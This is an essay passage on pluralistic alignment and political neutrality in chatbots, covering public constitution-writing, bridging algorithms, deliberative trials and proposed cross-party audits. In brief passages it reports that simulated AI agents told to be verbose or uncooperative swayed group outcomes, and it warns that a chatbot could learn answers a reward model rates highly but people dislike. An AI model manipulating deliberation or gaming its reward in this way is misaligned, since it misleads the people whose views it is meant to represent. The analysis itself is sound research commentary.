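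Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. It is a poor fit for a chatbot, because a user who asks once would get one side's view at random. It is also easy to test badly, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows with a hypothetical example. In a version adapted to political parties, 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are the same size. A model reverses these figures, giving 20% support when it answers as a Democrat and 80% when it answers as a Republican. Its average across the two parties is 50%, the same as the real average, even though it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each party.

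Overton pluralism looks more promising for contested questions, but somebody has to decide which views fall inside the window. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window can lead to false balance. A narrow one could leave out a view that millions of people hold. Developers can train models for this form of pluralism. Earlier researchers combined a main model with several models that represented particular communities, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for training a single small model instead.

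*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral, a moderate correlation. This may be because an answer can list five positions, four of them from the left. A federal agency that tests only for neutrality might therefore reject the model that represents the public's views most fully.

Few researchers have checked whether the people concerned recognise their own views in a model's answers. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found that only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to measure it against. None of the eligible work on Overton pluralism used a subgroup, such as members of one party, as its standard. A developer could fill this gap fairly cheaply by asking opponents of legal abortion whether they would endorse the model's summary of their position.

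The usual way of collecting preferences, which is to ask people to choose between models' answers, can miss values that many people hold. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a project from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as religious and secular ones. The researchers then gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of people's preferences.

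Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that hiring more conservative raters would often fail as a response to accusations of bias. In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, but if all the candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only choose the least bad one. The reward model then learns nothing about her preference for a religious reply. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional answer.

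To fix this, the researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the figure to 60%, and all four training methods they tested then learned people's differing preferences much better. The finding is limited because an AI judge classified the answers and because traditional values are not the same as Republican ones. Even so, it gives developers a practical way to change how they generate answers before they debate whom to hire.

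### User settings and the risk of a model for each party

Users could also choose a model's values themselves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) raises the possibility of several default versions of a model, each reflecting different values. Respondents in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked.

Settings would reduce complaints about slant, because nobody would have to use the other side's chatbot. But two neighbours who asked whether a tariff had raised prices might get different answers, and neither would see the other's. The market has already moved some way in this direction, with Grok and GPT recommending opposite parties' candidates in the midterms. Separate models could also weaken safety rules, because a company selling to one party's supporters would be tempted to drop any rule they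 associated with the other party, even one that prevented serious harm.

A developer could avoid most of this by limiting what the settings control. A user might choose the tone, the moral perspective or how much opposing argument to include, while factual claims and safety rules stay the same for everyone. The user should also make the choice openly, because a model that guesses a person's politics and adapts without saying so is only flattering them. Asking users has some public support. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum in which participants preferred AI agents that ask users about their norms to agents that make assumptions.

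### The public constitution of 2023

Even when users can change a model's settings, the company still writes the defaults, which most users probably never change. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, let members of the public write the principles for a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot.

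The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers started with 21 statements, including one in favour of prioritising marginalised communities and another against censorship. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements to choose from.

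They did not simply take the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. Statement A is supported by 90% of the large group and 40% of the small one, while statement B is supported by 70% of each. A would win an ordinary vote, 73% to 70%. But the consensus score multiplies the two groups' support, so A scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and B ranks higher with 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

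Neither would have entered the constitution, because the lowest qualifying score was 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each to reach that score, or at least 72% in one if the other is unanimous. The threshold resulted from the researchers' decision to keep 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, and was not chosen as a measure of consent. They then merged similar ideas, which left 75 principles, listed in a comparison published by Anthropic (2023).

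The public's principles and Anthropic's had about half their concepts in common, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

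The public constitution did not measurably move the model left or right. Its answers to opinion polls became two or three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. So ordinary Americans, voting without a company's guidance on politics, produced much the same policy of neutrality that companies have adopted.

The law paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose also govern everyone else. The scoring method weakens this objection because a large group cannot outvote a small one, but it does not protect dissenters within a group. The two groups were also based on how participants voted on the principles, not on party membership, so each may have included both Republicans and Democrats. A new trial could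 fix this by recording each participant's party and calculating the score across parties.

The method achieves high agreement by removing whatever divides people, so it can identify widely shared principles but not how to resolve conflicts between them. For example, knowing that people want a chatbot to be both honest and kind doesn't settle whether it should tell a grieving woman that her late husband's business was a fraud. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

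### Bridging methods beyond Polis

Huang and colleagues' score is an example of bridging, which ranks items by the support they get from people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied two bridging methods to statements from Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. One was the algorithm behind Community Notes, a feature that adds context to misleading posts on the social network X. X shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it as helpful.

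The algorithm doesn't need to know anyone's party. In simplified form, it predicts person $p$'s rating of note $s$ as

$$\hat{v}(s,p) = \mu + b_p + b_s + f_p f_s$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $b_p$ is how generously the person rates notes in general. The numbers $f_p$ and $f_s$ are the positions of the person and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm works out from past ratings. Their product is high when the person and the note are on the same side. The term $b_s$ is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm has allowed for partisanship. If only conservatives like a note, the product explains their ratings, so $b_s$ stays low and X does not show the note.

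*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using these ratings to train models that write notes. A developer could do the same for a chatbot's answers, with a reward model that predicts approval from both sides. This has the same weakness as balanced approval, because a true statement that one party rejects would score badly. The chatbot might also learn to give answers that the reward model rates highly but people don't like. Bridging is therefore safer for choosing principles than for training a reward model, because people can read and contest principles before anyone trains on them.

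### Later trials and what companies did with them

OpenAI's 2025 study relied more on people's judgments of specific answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

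The 80% figure is reassuring about most of the specification but is weak evidence about the partisan dispute, which concerns the topics where agreement was weakest. It also depends on how the ranking model interpreted the document. OpenAI describes how participants varied by age, gender, race, education and AI use, but not by party, so an average could hide an answer that nearly all Democrats liked and nearly all Republicans disliked.

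In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies were involved. Participants read briefing materials that outside organisations had checked for balance, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks but became more open to it if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

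Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, recruited 746 Americans with quotas that included political affiliation. Each person tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave average ratings of 7.6 to joining a discussion with AI agents themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone.

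| Trial | Participants | Differences by party | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Not measured; groups came from voting patterns | An experimental model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | None reported | Parts of the Model Spec |
| Stanford forum, 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | None reported | No model change announced |
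| Anthis and colleagues, 2026 | 746 Americans | Conservatives more satisfied with every process | No model |

Conservatives in the DeepMind study were more satisfied with all three processes, which is encouraging because conservatives have made most of the complaints about "woke AI". But they were volunteers from a survey website, and the study covered topics such as privacy, not abortion. They also had no other humans to argue with.

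The study also found that the process can be manipulated. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence on the result. Agents running on Claude had more influence than those running on four other models. A campaign group could coach its supporters to give their agents such instructions. Of the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

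The company kept the final decision in all of these trials. OpenAI selected the prompts, produced the answers that people ranked, and reviewed the proposed changes internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and it was less willing to change its highest-level rules. It had a fair reason to keep a veto, because people who judge one answer at a time may not consider what happens if a rule allows political manipulation of millions of users. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they approved of the final wording.

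The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. OpenAI's edits to its specification are a partial exception. Company-run exercises may also become harder to justify to both parties as trust in the companies divides along party lines. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

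### Outside checks

Another way is to let companies choose their models' values but allow critics to inspect the choice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the specification as a public reference point that people can use to criticise and improve the company's approach. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic names the authors, thanks outside reviewers and lists several Claude models among the contributors. A sceptical conservative would want to know who the reviewers were and which of their objections Anthropic rejected.

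*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that publishing a constitution can do harm, because the more thorough a company's document is, the more it seems to settle questions that the public should still be debating. This is a danger if officials treat the constitution as a substitute for law. But a company that kept its rules secret would make the same choices with less opposition. Developers could make contested rules seem less settled by publishing the main objections beside each one, as courts publish dissenting opinions.

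A specification cannot show that a model follows it, so somebody has to test the model. Reviewers from both parties could do this without relying on an AI grader to decide where the political centre is. A panel might have equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, plus some independents. Each side would write half the prompts, and everyone would judge the answers without knowing which model produced them.

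Suppose the panel reads 100 answers. Republicans object to 30, Democrats object to 10, and both object to eight of the same answers. Those eight are the clearest failures, because the reviewers' politics can't easily explain the shared objections. The 22 answers that only Republicans rejected need a closer look, since some may be slanted and others may be accurate statements that Republicans dislike. The panel could publish both figures, with its reasons, so readers can judge.

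Panels of partisans can deadlock. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes to act, and no party may hold more than three of its six seats, so it has often failed to decide politically sensitive cases. An audit panel that only publishes findings doesn't need a majority. Westwood and his colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats both saw a left lean in nearly all the models they judged, which suggests that partisans can agree. It would be harder to deal with something both parties might want to hide, such as criticism of Congress, and the panel would include independents partly for that reason.

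No major developer appears to have a standing audit of this kind. Companies may be reluctant partly because an audit could give their critics an official-looking list of bad answers. Regular audits of every leading model would reduce this risk, because readers could compare each company's score with its competitors' instead of judging a few answers out of context.

Audits go out of date whenever a company edits a prompt or retrains a model. Companies would therefore need to keep a public record of each change to their value rules, with the old and new wording, the reason for the change and whether a government had asked for it. Recording government requests would help expose informal government pressure. A company could still leave things out, as xAI's published prompts left out instructions that reached Grok through separate code. Auditors could look for unrecorded changes by asking the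 model the same questions every week and investigating any sudden shift in its answers.

### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Would critics from either party accept the process? | Can an outsider verify it? | Would it survive a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared minimum | In general terms, but not always in specific cases | Partly; tests can miss rare behaviour | Probably, if both parties value control of AI |
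| Answers that cover several views | If each side recognises its own view | Yes, by asking people who hold each view | Yes, unless officials redefine which views are reasonable |
| User settings | Probably, since users choose | Yes, by comparing answers across settings | Yes |
| Company-run public input | Doubtful while the company keeps the final say | Partly; internal reviews stay private | Yes, though a company could rerun it to please new officials |
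| Bridging | More likely if the groups match the parties | Yes, if the votes and code are public | Yes, as long as both groups must agree |
| Cross-party audits and records of changes | More likely than for a company's own tests | Yes, if auditors can test the version people use | Only if one party can't dismiss the auditors |

Bridging is easier to verify than one might expect. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and their code, so a critic can recalculate which statements should have qualified. OpenAI also released its participants' responses, but nobody outside the company can repeat its internal review.

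Anything that officials run faces its hardest test when the government changes. If a president created an audit panel by executive order, the next president could abolish it the same way. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The proposal is about how fast AI should develop, but such an assembly could also consider models' values. An election in one country would not dissolve it, but without government backing it would presumably depend on companies to follow its decisions voluntarily.

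Making the values hard to change would be a mistake. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is far too early for Anthropic to make its constitution difficult to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. Gabriel adds that developers should not tie AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for countries to develop their own models, would have the public keep revising each model's constitution. A government running such a process could manipulate it, so the rules about who takes part and how their votes count need more protection than the principles.

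American politicians will soon have a chance to try something like Rawls's veil of ignorance. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, Trump remains president until 2029, and nobody knows who will follow him. Legislators who wrote the rules for an audit panel now would not know which party would be in power when the panel published its findings.
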